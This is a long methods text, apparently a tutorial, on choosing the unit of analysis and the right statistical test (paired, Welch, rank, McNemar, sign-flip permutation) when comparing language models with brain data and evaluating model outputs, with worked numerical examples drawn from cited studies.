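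Because an average over all sentences can hide differences between them, Wu and colleagues also estimated, for each participant, whether the image-trained model did relatively better on sentences that describe something visible. It did in two of the three pairs, where visual content explained 2.0% and 2.8% of the variation between sentences. Testing these estimates across participants shows whether other readers would have the same pattern. Generalising to new texts would require more articles, because all 52 participants read the same sentences from five articles.

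At the other extreme, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, averaged the brain activity of four people watching the sitcom *Friends* and predicted the average in 1,000 parcels. In one experiment, they zeroed the 98 features of the model Qwen3-Omni that were most closely related to the brain data. This reduced the brain score by 0.010 more than zeroing 98 control features did. A Wilcoxon test across 709 parcels gave p = 4.1 × 10⁻⁵⁵.

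That p-value comes from one average brain. The researchers measured the effect on parts of two half-episodes, at most 240 time points or six minutes of video, and every parcel's score depends on the same video. A p-value of 4.1 × 10⁻⁵⁵ corresponds to an effect about 15.6 standard errors from zero. If the errors in different parcels had an average correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 72, the effect would be only 1.8 standard errors from zero, and the p-value would be about 0.06. The control features were also less active than the brain-related ones at single tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

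For another analysis in the paper, Zhang and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling parcels, and they describe those intervals as "optimistic (too narrow)" because parcels are spatially correlated.

### Neighbouring parcels

Nearby parcels resemble each other because they often have related functions and share a blood supply, and because researchers usually smooth the images, which mixes signals across boundaries. This resemblance, called spatial autocorrelation, complicates comparisons between two maps of the brain, such as a map of brain scores and a map of a chemical receptor.

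Suppose each map consists of 20 uniform patches of 20 parcels, and the maps have a correlation of 0.3. A test that counts all 400 parcels gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁹. But there are only 20 patches, and a test that counts those gives 0.20. Real maps change gradually and have no clear patches to count, so researchers need another way to find out how large a correlation could arise by chance.

The usual solution is a spin test, which Alexander-Bloch, Shou and colleagues (2018) set out in *On testing for spatial correspondence between maps of human brain structure and function*. The researcher projects the surface of each hemisphere onto a sphere, rotates one map by a random angle and gives every parcel the value that lands closest to it. Rotation keeps neighbouring values together, so the rotated map is as smooth as the original, but its values are in the wrong places. The researcher recalculates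 the correlation after each of several thousand rotations. The p-value is the share of rotations that give a correlation at least as strong as the real one.

A rotation moves some parcels into the part of the sphere that has no cortex, where the two hemispheres are joined, and those parcels lose their values. Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020) avoid rotations by generating random maps with the same smoothness as the original. In *Comparing spatial null models for brain maps*, Markello and Misic (2021) found that methods that ignore spatial autocorrelation consistently produce too many false positives. Methods that allow for it produced fewer, but still too many.

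A spin test lets researchers use parcels as units, but only for a claim about the two maps. If both maps are averages over eight people, the test can't show whether the maps of eight other people would match.

### What ρ = 0.72 counts

Guo and colleagues' main result is also a comparison of maps. They divided GPT-2 XL's features for meaning into five groups (concrete things, events, emotions, social content and space) and the brain's language areas into five regions. Using earlier neuroscience research, they predicted which regions each group would be most closely related to, selecting 10 of the 25 combinations of group and region. The correlation between these predictions and the brain scores of the 25 combinations was ρ = 0.72 (p < 0.001).

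The units in this test are the 25 combinations. Each has a single score for the whole group of eight participants, so the number of participants doesn't enter the calculation. Guo and colleagues got the p-value by shuffling the labels of the five feature groups and the five regions 10,000 times and counting how often the match was as good as the real one. A low p-value therefore means the predictions fit better with the right labels than with nearly all of the shuffled ones. It doesn't measure how much ρ would change with other listeners or stories.

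The match is close. Because a prediction is either 1 or 0, ρ cannot exceed 0.85. Random features gave 0.04, and ordinary ratings of single words gave 0.31. The published 95% confidence interval, 0.48 to 0.88, is harder to interpret, because its upper end is above the 0.85 maximum and the interval is nearly what a standard formula gives for 25 independent observations (0.45 to 0.87).

The 25 combinations aren't independent, though. The predicted regions for concrete things and for space are the same two adjacent ones, the angular gyrus and the posterior temporal cortex. These pairings account for 4 of the 10 predictions. If features for objects and places tend to be active in the same passages, all four could succeed or fail together. Shuffling whole rows and columns is better than shuffling the 25 scores separately because it keeps some of this dependence.

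The paper gives inconsistent counts for a second test. It reports that seven combinations were individually significant after correction and that six of them were among the 10 predicted, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.007. But its description of the significant combinations names eight, all among the predictions.

Another of Guo and colleagues' tests, of whether different regions favour different groups of features, does take participants into account. The result is F(16, 112) = 3.87, where the 112 error degrees of freedom are 16 × 7 and reflect eight participants. This is evidence that regions differ in people like these, but not that the differences match the predictions. The simplest way to test for that match in a population would be to calculate ρ separately for each participant. If all eight values were positive, even a test that used only their signs would give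 p = 0.008.

### Neighbouring time points

Time points are as closely related as parcels, because blood oxygen changes slowly. This temporal autocorrelation affects both the brain score and its p-value.

If a researcher picks a random 10% of the time points for testing and trains on the rest, about 99% of the test points have an immediate neighbour in the training data. The signal two seconds earlier or later is almost the same, so a regression can score well without any information about language if its predictors merely identify the moment in the recording.

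Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* by reanalysing three datasets from an influential comparison of language models with brains. With shuffled splits, simple predictors that encoded only which moments were close together scored higher than the language models. In the fMRI dataset they focused on, these predictors also accounted for most of the variance that the models explained. They then tested on unbroken stretches of data. According to Jia's *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), a later study by Hadidi and colleagues (2026) also found that shuffled splits, word rate and position in the text strongly affect brain scores.

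Testing across participants doesn't solve this, because a shuffled split raises every participant's score. Researchers have to keep neighbouring data on the same side of the split. Guo and colleagues hold out whole stories, Wu and colleagues hold out whole articles, and Zhang and colleagues train on five seasons of *Friends* and test on the sixth. Caucheteux and colleagues hold out unbroken tenths of the recording, so only the time points near the edges of each tenth have close neighbours in the training data.

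Even with a proper split, a correlation over 300 time points is less certain than one over 300 independent observations. If successive time points have a correlation of a in one series and b in the other, and this correlation fades steadily over time, the effective number of time points is roughly

n × (1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

With a = b = 0.8, 300 time points are equivalent to about 66 independent ones. A correlation of 0.15 would have a p-value of 0.009 if all 300 were independent, but the corrected p-value is 0.23.

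A circular-shift test avoids estimating a and b. The researcher slides one series along the other, wrapping the end around to the start, and recalculates the correlation. Each series keeps its own slow changes but loses its alignment with the other. Zhang and colleagues used this method to check whether brain-related features in different models are active at the same moments. Across 12,044 shifts, the real correlations of 0.51 to 0.53 were more than 13 times the largest shifted value. Shifts that differ by one time point give almost the same result, so these aren't 12,044 separate comparisons, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

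### When half the scores are positive

Jia's study shows how different a result can look when the unit changes. Jia compares eight small language models with recordings from electrodes in the brain and from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. The main table has 11,232 rows, each a combination of choices such as dataset, model and layer. Jia reports that 5,541 rows had positive scores and 5,819 improved on a baseline of simple features such as word timing, and calls both results widespread.

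But 5,541 is 49% of the rows, and 5,819 is 52%. If the models predicted nothing and the scores varied randomly around zero, about half would still be positive. The averages over participants are also close to zero.

| Dataset | Participants | Mean score (bootstrap interval) | Gain over simple features | Difference from the strongest control (bootstrap interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain Treebank (electrodes) | 10 | 0.0058 (−0.0026 to 0.0141) | −0.0270 | −0.0673 (−0.2147 to −0.0008) |
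| MEG-MASC (MEG) | 11 | −0.0001 (−0.0025 to 0.0026) | 0.0077 | −0.0627 (−0.2226 to −0.0038) |
| Podcast ECoG (electrodes) | 8 | 0.0033 (−0.0048 to 0.0123) | −0.0144 | −0.0440 (−0.2012 to 0.0000) |

The intervals for all three gains over simple features include zero. Jia treats the participants as the source of independent evidence and uses the row counts only to describe what the study covered.

The last column probably makes the models look worse than they are, because Jia compares each model with whichever control scored highest in that row, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The controls include random features and shifted copies of the real features. But even when compared with five types of control one at a time, the models beat only the shifted copies, and only by 0.0023.

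Jia also checks 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and type of linguistic information individually. Under a stricter rule, 67 beat their controls: 38 in one electrode dataset, 29 in the other and none in MEG. Some of these effects may be real, since all 67 involve just two of the six types of information. But agreement between the eight models doesn't count as replication, because they all predict the same few people's brain activity.

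This doesn't show that language models can't predict brain activity. Jia's models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the averages seem to combine good configurations with poor ones. Guo and colleagues' much higher scores come from fMRI data with about six hours of recordings per person.

### Few people, many hours

Collecting that much data usually means scanning few people. Smith and Little (2018) defend this approach in *Small Is Beautiful*, arguing that each participant can serve as a separate replication. A researcher who measures one person precisely enough to establish an effect, then finds it again in a second and third person, has replicated the result within a single study. Analysing each brain separately also preserves detail that a group average would blur, because brains differ in shape and layout.

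The variance formula implies that measuring the same person for another hour helps if people differ little and the measurements are noisy, but that only adding more people helps if people differ a lot.

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, analysed brain scans of eight people who heard each of 200 sentences three times in a high-resolution scanner. The repetitions let the researchers select voxels that responded reliably to the same sentence. They predicted these voxels' signals from features of Gemma 2 2B, the model also used in the story experiment, and checked whether the same features were useful in each person. They used two other datasets for replication.

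A feature that marks descriptions of scenery helped predict 156 of 160 voxels that favour abstract sentences, presumably because those voxels are less active for concrete scenes. Each person had 20 such voxels, so even if all four exceptions came from one person, the feature helped predict 16 of that person's voxels. The result is therefore better summarised as eight out of eight people than as 156 out of 160 voxels. Lepori and colleagues also chose these voxels because their activity followed the same pattern over the 200 sentences, which guarantees some agreement. Everyone heard the same sentences, so the study replicates the result across people but not across texts.

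If all eight participants in a study test positive for an effect, that is good evidence that most people have it. Suppose a share γ of people have the effect, and the test always detects it in them but gives a false positive in 5% of the others. A randomly chosen participant then tests positive with probability γ + 0.05(1 − γ). For all eight to test positive with a probability of at least 5%, γ must be at least 0.67. Four positive results from four participants only support a share of at least 0.45. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) develop a Bayesian version of this reasoning in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*.

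This is a narrower claim than one about the average size of an effect. It also assumes that the participants represent the population, but Zhang and colleagues' four participants were right-handed native or bilingual French speakers with advanced English, who are not typical of people who watch *Friends*.

Each of those four people had watched about 65 hours of video, enough to analyze each person separately. Zhang and colleagues fit separate encoding models to each person when they ranked seven models by brain score, and the four rankings were nearly the same (average correlation 0.96). But they tested the effect of zeroing features on the average of all four people. Readers can't tell whether that effect appeared in everyone or was strong in one person, so the study loses the main advantage of its design.

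Checking each participant's result can also reveal weak evidence. In an exploratory analysis, Guo and colleagues added a measure of how unexpected the content was, which raised the average brain score by 0.018 (p < 0.01). The score rose in seven of the eight participants. A test that used only the direction of each person's change, not its size, would give p = 0.07. Such a test is less sensitive, but it shows how much a result from eight people can depend on one of them.

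### A thousand responses are not a thousand people

Behavioural studies can make the opposite mistake and treat one model as many people. Suppose 1,000 people rate a moral dilemma from 1 to 7, and a researcher collects 1,000 responses to the same question from one language model. Entering both groups into a two-sample test with n = 1,000 each would treat the model as 1,000 people.

The people differ in upbringing, beliefs and mood, and the spread of their answers reflects those differences. The model's responses all come from the same weights and prompt, and differ only because the software draws tokens at random. They are more like repeated answers from one person who forgets the question each time than answers from different people.

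The researcher controls the size of the spread by setting the temperature, a number the software divides each token's score by before turning the scores into probabilities. If two possible answers have scores that differ by 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it always picks the same answer and the spread disappears. An effect size that divides a difference by the model's standard deviation therefore depends on the temperature the researcher chose.

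Suppose the people's average rating is 4.30 with a standard deviation of 1.40, and the model's is 4.45 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error of the difference is 0.045, t is 3.3, and the p-value is about 0.001. The result is valid if the claim is about this exact prompt at this temperature. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the people's ratings, because the model's average is accurate to about 0.01.

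Now suppose the researcher words the dilemma in ten ways, and the model's average rating varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the overall average is still 4.45, its standard error is 0.25/√10 = 0.079, and the comparison with people gives a p-value of about 0.12. (A full comparison would also give people the different wordings, since their answers may change too.)

Using a model to imitate a sample of people is easier to justify, because models learn from text by millions of writers and the probabilities of different answers might reflect how common those answers are. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 thousands of descriptions based on real survey participants and compared its answers with theirs. The descriptions differ as well as the random draws, so a researcher can count descriptions. But they are still prompts to one model,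 and researchers have to check against human data whether the spread of its answers matches that of people's.

A sample of model responses often may not match a sample of human participants. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tried to replicate 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5. They couldn't analyse six of them because the model gave the same answer almost every time, including to questions about politics and morality. In one follow-up, the answer stayed the same when they changed the demographic details in the prompt. Newer models may vary more or less than GPT-3.5. But if a model gives the same answer every time, a sample of 1,000 responses contains only one distinct answer, and the usual standard error is zero however many responses the researcher collects.

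## When does a comparison need a paired, Welch or non-parametric test?

Once a researcher has chosen the unit of analysis, the design of the experiment largely determines the test, though no test can correct for a badly chosen unit. If the researcher measures every unit under both conditions, the test should be paired. If each condition has its own units, the test should be one for independent groups, and Welch's t-test is usually a better default than Student's. Both designs also have non-parametric tests, which replace the assumption of normally distributed data with weaker ones.

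### The same prompts in both conditions

A paired t-test reduces each unit to one difference between its two measurements, then tests whether those differences average zero:

t = d̄ / (s_d/√n), with n − 1 degrees of freedom

Here d̄ is the mean of the differences, s_d is their standard deviation and n is the number of pairs. In the steering experiment, with 10 story openings and 50 responses to each in both conditions, n is 10. The differences had a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which would fit these ten values:

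0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.4

As before, t is 1.58 and p is 0.15.

Suppose the researcher ignores the pairing and compares the ten steered averages with the ten unsteered ones as independent groups. Each average has a variance of 0.136 + 0.064 + 0.8/50 = 0.216, so the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.216/10) = 0.208. Welch's test then gives t = 0.96 and p ≈ 0.35. The unit of analysis is right this time, but the test is too conservative because it counts differences between openings as noise.

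The gain from pairing depends on the correlation r between a unit's two measurements. If both conditions have the same variance, the paired standard error is √(1 − r) times the unpaired one. Here r is 0.136/0.216 = 0.63, which reduces the standard error from 0.208 to 0.126. Pairing also halves the degrees of freedom. With 10 pairs, they fall from 18 to 9, so t has to exceed 2.26 instead of 2.10 to reach p < 0.05. A correlation of about 0.14 is enough to make up for that.

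The correlation can be far higher than 0.63. Nadaf calculated how strongly the first step of training on insecure code pushes a model towards misaligned answers, and did the same for identical code presented as teaching material. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.99 across 75 groups of prompts. The average difference was 1.30 million in Nadaf's units, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.88 million. Without pairing, the interval would have been about ten times as wide, from roughly −4.5 to 7.1 million, and the difference would have been undetectable.

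However, a paired test needs a real connection between the two members of each pair. In the steering experiment, the seventh steered response to an opening and the seventh unsteered one are separate random draws that share only the opening, so the researcher averaged the responses before subtracting. Pairing the responses arbitrarily would produce 500 differences that are still clustered by opening.

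### When ignoring clusters makes a test too cautious

Pseudoreplication usually makes p-values too small, but in a paired design it can make them too large. In the steering example, a variance of 0.064 came from steering affecting some openings more than others. Suppose this 0.064 were instead ordinary variation between openings, and steering had the same effect on every opening. A single response would still have a total variance of 1, so a test that treats the 500 responses in each condition as independent would have the same standard error as before, 0.063. But all the variation between openings would cancel when one condition is subtracted from the other. Each difference would have a variance of 2 × 0.8/50 = 0.032, and the paired standard error would be √(0.032/10) = 0.057.

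The test on responses now has the larger standard error because it counts differences between openings as noise. If the true effect were zero, it would give a false positive only about 3% of the time. That sounds harmless, but a test that is too cautious also misses more real effects. (The paired test wouldn't necessarily give the smaller p-value in a particular experiment. With the same difference of 0.20, it gives p = 0.006 with 9 degrees of freedom, compared with 0.002 for the test on responses.)

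The general condition follows from the two variance formulas. Let σ_P² be the variance between prompts that both conditions share, σ_PC² the prompt-by-condition variance in each condition, and k the number of responses per prompt and condition. A test on responses is overconfident if

(k − 1)σ_PC² > σ_P²

and too cautious if the inequality goes the other way. With k = 50 and σ_P² = 0.136, the two errors cancel when σ_PC² is about 0.003. The example's 0.064 is over 20 times that. More responses per prompt make the left side larger, so a large experiment is overconfident unless the effect is almost identical for every prompt.

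Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, found both lost power and false positives in simulations of neuroscience experiments where each animal or cell culture (a cluster) supplies measurements under both conditions. When clusters differed only in their general level, a t-test on individual observations had about 25% less power than an analysis that allowed for the clusters, given a small effect, ten clusters and an intraclass correlation of 0.5. When the effect varied between clusters but averaged zero, the same t-test gave false positives about 20% to 50% of the time. Even a variance in the effect of 0.025, half of what the researchers call small, could raise the rate to about 20%.

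When the clusters also differed strongly in their average level, the t-test's false positive rate rose to only about 35%, because the two errors partly offset each other, as the inequality implies. A paired t-test on cluster averages kept the correct false positive rate in every case, although with ten clusters it had somewhat less power than a model of all the observations.

### Different prompts in each condition

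Pairing isn't always possible. A researcher who compares prompts about medicine with prompts about sport has different prompts in each group, and so does one who compares questions that a model refuses with questions that it answers. Student's t-test for two independent groups assumes that both have the same variance. It pools the two sample variances, giving more weight to the larger group:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / (s_p√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where s_p² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

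Welch's test keeps the variances separate:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Its degrees of freedom depend on how much of the uncertainty comes from each group:

ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)]

Suppose a researcher has 10 prompts of a rare kind, where a feature's activation has a standard deviation of 2, and 40 prompts of a common kind, where it has a standard deviation of 1. The group means differ by 1. Student's t-test pools the variances into 1.56, which is much closer to the larger group's variance of 1 than to the smaller group's variance of 4. The standard error is 0.44, t is 2.26 with 48 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.03.

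Welch's test uses a standard error of √(4/10 + 1/40) = 0.65, so t is 1.53. About 94% of the squared standard error comes from the ten rare prompts, so the test has only 10.2 degrees of freedom, barely more than the 9 it would have with those ten alone. The p-value is about 0.16.

| Standard deviations | Student's p | Welch's p | Student's false positive rate at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in the group of 10, 1 in the group of 40 | 0.03 | 0.16 | about 18% |
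| 1 in the group of 10, 2 in the group of 40 | 0.13 | 0.03 | about 0.5% |

In the second row, the larger group has the larger spread, and Student's test misses a difference that Welch's test detects. When the groups are the same size, both tests give the same t and differ only in their degrees of freedom, which is one reason to collect equal numbers of prompts.

Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017), in *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test*, argue that equal variances are rare in psychology and that Welch's test loses little when the variances are equal. They also reject the common procedure of testing whether the variances differ and then choosing a t-test accordingly. Krishnamachari describes that procedure in a tutorial for engineers, but prefers Welch's test in cases of doubt. A preliminary test rarely detects unequal variances in small samples,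 where the choice of t-test matters most.

However, Welch's test produced too many false positives in de Winter's (2025) simulations of skewed data, reported in the dataset for *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test*. The dataset also confirms that the test keeps its false positive rate near 5% for normally distributed data with unequal variances. With skewed data, the rate can be too high when one group is small and has a long upper tail. If the sample contains nothing from the tail, its mean and standard deviation are both too low, so the estimate is wrong but looks precise.

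De Winter also questions whether the comparison between the two tests matters. Groups with different variances usually have different means too, so the null hypothesis would rarely be true and false positives would be rare. Steering may be an exception, because a vector that raises a feature's activation for some prompts and lowers it for others can increase the spread without changing the mean. Researchers also usually report how large a difference is, and Student's standard error would give the wrong confidence interval even when the means differ. Welch's test therefore remains the better default for comparing means, but it needs more prompts if the activations are strongly skewed.

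### What rank tests compare

Activations are often skewed, especially for sparse autoencoder features, which are inactive on most tokens and occasionally very active. Rank tests use only the order of the measurements, which limits the influence of extreme values. Their null hypotheses are not about medians, although researchers often describe them as if they were.

| Test | Design | How it works | Null hypothesis |
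|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Two measurements of each unit | Ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, then adds up the ranks of the positive ones | The differences are distributed symmetrically around zero |
| Mann-Whitney | Two independent groups | Counts how often a value from one group exceeds a value from the other, over all possible pairs | Both groups have the same distribution |
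| Kruskal-Wallis | Three or more independent groups | Ranks all the values together and compares the groups' average ranks | All groups have the same distribution |
| Friedman | Three or more measurements of each unit | Ranks the conditions within each unit and compares their average ranks | Every order of the conditions is equally likely within each unit |

The Gemini audit used both of the last two tests, Kruskal-Wallis for responses and Friedman for prompts.

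Suppose steering raises a feature's activation by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 5.0 in ten openings. Every change is positive, but the paired t-test gives p = 0.17 because the value of 5.0 increases the standard deviation even more than the mean. The signed-rank test gives p = 0.002 because the largest difference has rank 10 whether it is 0.5 or 5.0. For normal data, Krishnamachari gives the signed-rank test an efficiency of about 0.95 relative to the paired t-test, so the rank test with 100 prompts has about the same power as the t-test with 95.

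However, a rank test can reject its null hypothesis even when the average effect is zero. Suppose steering lowers a feature by about 0.1 in 36 of 40 openings and raises it by about 0.9 in the other four. The mean change is zero, but the signed-rank test gives a p-value below 0.001 because the differences aren't symmetric around zero. This result is useful to a researcher who wants to know what happens in a typical opening, but it would be misleading in a paper about the average effect. If symmetry is doubtful and the claim is about the median, Krishnamachari recommends the sign test, which uses only the direction of each difference.

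The Mann-Whitney test mainly detects whether values from one group tend to be larger than values from the other. It is a test of medians only if the two distributions have similar shapes. Cliff's delta, a related effect size, is the probability that a random value from the first group is larger minus the probability that it is smaller. In Nadaf's comparison of insecure and educational code, delta was only 0.075. A Mann-Whitney test that treated the 75 pairs of results as two independent groups would give a p-value of about 0.43, while Nadaf's paired test gave about 0.0001. The effect was tiny compared with the differences between prompts, but fairly consistent within each prompt.

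Features that are often inactive cause another difficulty. The usual version of the signed-rank test drops any opening for which the feature's average activation is the same in both conditions, because the difference is zero. If a feature is active in only six of 40 openings, n is 6.

Switching from a t-test to a Mann-Whitney test does little to address clustered data, because ranking doesn't make observations independent. If a prompt tends to produce high activations, its responses also tend to have high ranks. For normally distributed measurements with a correlation of ρ, the correlation between their ranks is (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2). An intraclass correlation of 0.20 therefore becomes 0.19. With 50 responses per prompt, the design effect for the mean of one condition falls only from 10.8 to 10.4.

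### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many measurements of model behaviour have only two values, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a judge calls it misaligned. McNemar's test is the paired test for such outcomes. It uses only the discordant pairs, in which the two measurements disagree. Let b be the number of pairs where only the first measurement is positive and c the number where only the second is. The null hypothesis is that both measurements have the same overall rate of positive outcomes, or equivalently that a discordant pair is equally likely to count towards b or c. Under this hypothesis, b is distributed like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

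*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems. Both methods solve seven and both fail on four. The new method alone solves eight, and the old method alone solves one. The accuracies are 75% and 40%, but the test uses only the nine discordant problems. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 is 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, so p = 0.039.

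The 11 problems on which the methods agree affect the difference in accuracy but not this p-value. If the methods agreed on 1,991 problems instead of 11, the difference would fall from 35 percentage points to 0.35, but p would still be 0.039.

For larger counts, researchers often use an approximation. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which compares two ways of scoring the same sentence pairs, uses

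χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

with one degree of freedom. For the 8-to-1 split, this gives χ² = 4 and p = 0.046. The exact test is easy to compute, so there is little reason to approximate with so few pairs. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, switches to the approximation only at 25 discordant pairs.

The choice of test depends on the study's design. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which measures how well models handle individual characters, uses McNemar's test to compare two models on the same items, or one model with and without a thinking mode. It uses a chi-square test for independent groups to compare English text with random strings, because these items are not matched.

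McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) applies it to tokens when comparing two models' ability to find the dictionary form of Yiddish words. Pairing by token removes differences in difficulty between tokens, but if one model consistently gets a common word wrong, each occurrence of that word can add a discordant pair. Thirty occurrences of a single word that one model gets right and the other gets wrong would alone give a p-value of about two in a billion. The test's p-values may therefore be too small for a claim about words or sentences in general.

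The same applies to the steering experiment if a judge labels each response as fearful or not. McNemar's test is appropriate if there is one response per opening and condition. If there are 50 responses, the researcher should calculate the share of fearful responses for each opening in each condition and use a paired test on the ten differences.

### Flipping the signs

A sign-flip permutation test doesn't need a formula for the standard error or assume that the data are normal. If the steering vector has no effect on any of the ten openings, the steered and unsteered averages for each opening come from the same distribution. Swapping the two averages changes the sign of their difference, so a positive difference is as likely as a negative one of the same size.

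Ten differences have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of signs. The researcher calculates the mean for every combination and counts how many of these means are at least as far from zero as the observed mean of 0.20. For the ten differences listed earlier, 180 means meet this criterion, so p = 180/1,024 = 0.18.

| Test | What it uses | p |
|---|---|---|
| t-test on responses | 500 values per condition | 0.002 |
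| Welch's test on prompt averages | 10 values per condition | 0.35 |
| Paired t-test | 10 differences | 0.15 |
| Sign-flip test | 10 differences | 0.18 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Ranks of 10 differences | 0.19 |
| Sign test | 7 increases and 3 decreases | 0.34 |

The three tests that use both the size and the sign of the paired differences give nearly the same result. The large discrepancies come from choosing the wrong unit, ignoring the pairing or discarding the size of the differences.

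The sign-flip test assumes that the units are independent, so that each sign can flip separately, and that each difference is symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. The symmetry holds if steering has no effect on any opening. If steering has positive and negative effects that average to zero, the test is exact only if those effects are also symmetric, though it becomes approximately correct with many openings.

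Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. *evalci* does it for up to 12 items, or 4,096 combinations, but Nadaf's 75 groups of prompts have about 4 × 10²² combinations. For larger samples, researchers try a random selection and calculate

p = (1 + number of random flips at least as extreme as the real result) / (1 + number of random flips)

The real data are one of the possible arrangements, so the formula adds one to both counts. Without this correction, a researcher could report p = 0, even though the observed result always has some chance of occurring. With 10,000 random flips, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001. Nadaf's p-value for the comparison of insecure and educational code is at this limit, and Nadaf explains that such values aren't estimates. The confidence interval suggests a true p-value of around 0.00004, but measuring it would take many more flips.

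The number of units also limits how small the p-value can be, and more computation cannot lower that limit. If all ten differences are positive, only one other combination of signs, all negative, gives a mean as far from zero. The smallest two-sided p-value is therefore 2/1,024, or about 0.002. For eight participants in a brain study, it is 2/256, or about 0.008.

For independent groups, the researcher shuffles the condition labels among the units instead of flipping signs. The limit then depends on the number of ways to divide the units into groups.

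| Design | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pairs | 32 | 0.063 |
| 8 pairs | 256 | 0.008 |
| 10 pairs | 1,024 | 0.002 |
| 3 units per group | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 units per group | 70 | 0.029 |
| 10 units per group | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

A typical mouse experiment with three animals per group can't reach p < 0.05 with a permutation test, however large the effect. The Wilcoxon and Mann-Whitney tests have the same limits because they are permutation tests on ranks. A t-test can give a much smaller p-value from the same few units, but only because it assumes a normal distribution, and three animals per group are too few to check that assumption.

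Shuffling labels assumes that both groups have the same distribution under the null hypothesis, including the same variance. If the groups have 10 and 40 members and a researcher uses the raw difference in means as the test statistic, unequal variances cause much the same errors as in Student's test. Computing Welch's t for each shuffle instead largely corrects this in samples of reasonable size.

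A permutation test also has to rearrange units that are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. If the researcher shuffled the labels of all 1,000 responses in the steering experiment, the p-value would be about 0.002, the same as for the t-test on responses. Flipping the labels for a whole opening at once keeps its responses together. The study of retrieval heads similarly shuffled labels only within layers.

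### Few units and the central limit theorem

A t-test on prompt averages is exact for any number of independent prompts if their differences follow a normal distribution. Otherwise, the test relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the mean of many independent observations is approximately normal even if the observations aren't. The number of observations needed depends on the data. Krishnamachari gives 30 as a common rule of thumb for moderately skewed data.

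Researchers who evaluate language models often calculate a 95% confidence interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This treats the standard deviation as known. With ten units, the correct multiplier for normal data is 2.26, which makes the interval 15% wider. With 60 units it is 2.00, so the difference is negligible. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break European law, uses 1.96 with 600 requests derived from 60 originals. It also accounts for the clustering of requests by original, which matters far more than the multiplier.

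Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem are too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Wilson's method, which is designed for proportions, gives about 84% to 100%.

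Bowyer and colleagues also simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3 to 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The intervals were worse for smaller samples and also failed when the questions were clustered or when two models answered the same few questions. Correcting the standard error for clustering wasn't enough in small samples. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior distribution for the accuracy.

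The main simulations favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the true accuracies came from the same distribution that those methods assumed. But in further tests with other distributions, the Bayesian methods generally did no worse than the usual intervals and often did better. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual intervals work with thousands of questions, but they give no exact threshold because it depends on the data and is hard to know in advance.

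A year later, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, agreed about the problem but favored a different solution for paired yes-or-no outcomes. In simulations with 15 to 100 items, a simple correction by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method and controlled false positives better. The correction adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the total. In the example with 20 problems, the counts of 8 and 1 become 9 and 2, the total becomes 22, and the interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 5 to 58 percentage points.

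For p-values, Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test for numeric scores and a variant of McNemar's test for yes-or-no outcomes. The variant counts only half the probability of the observed split, because the exact test's p-values tend to be too large. In the 8-to-1 example, it lowers p from 0.039 to 0.021. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff based partly on judgment.

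Arawjo also advises strongly against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, because nearly all versions were too narrow. Krishnamachari recommends the bootstrap as the default for engineering data and warns mainly about samples smaller than eight. Arawjo's advice is better supported for language model scores, since it comes from simulations of that kind of data. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

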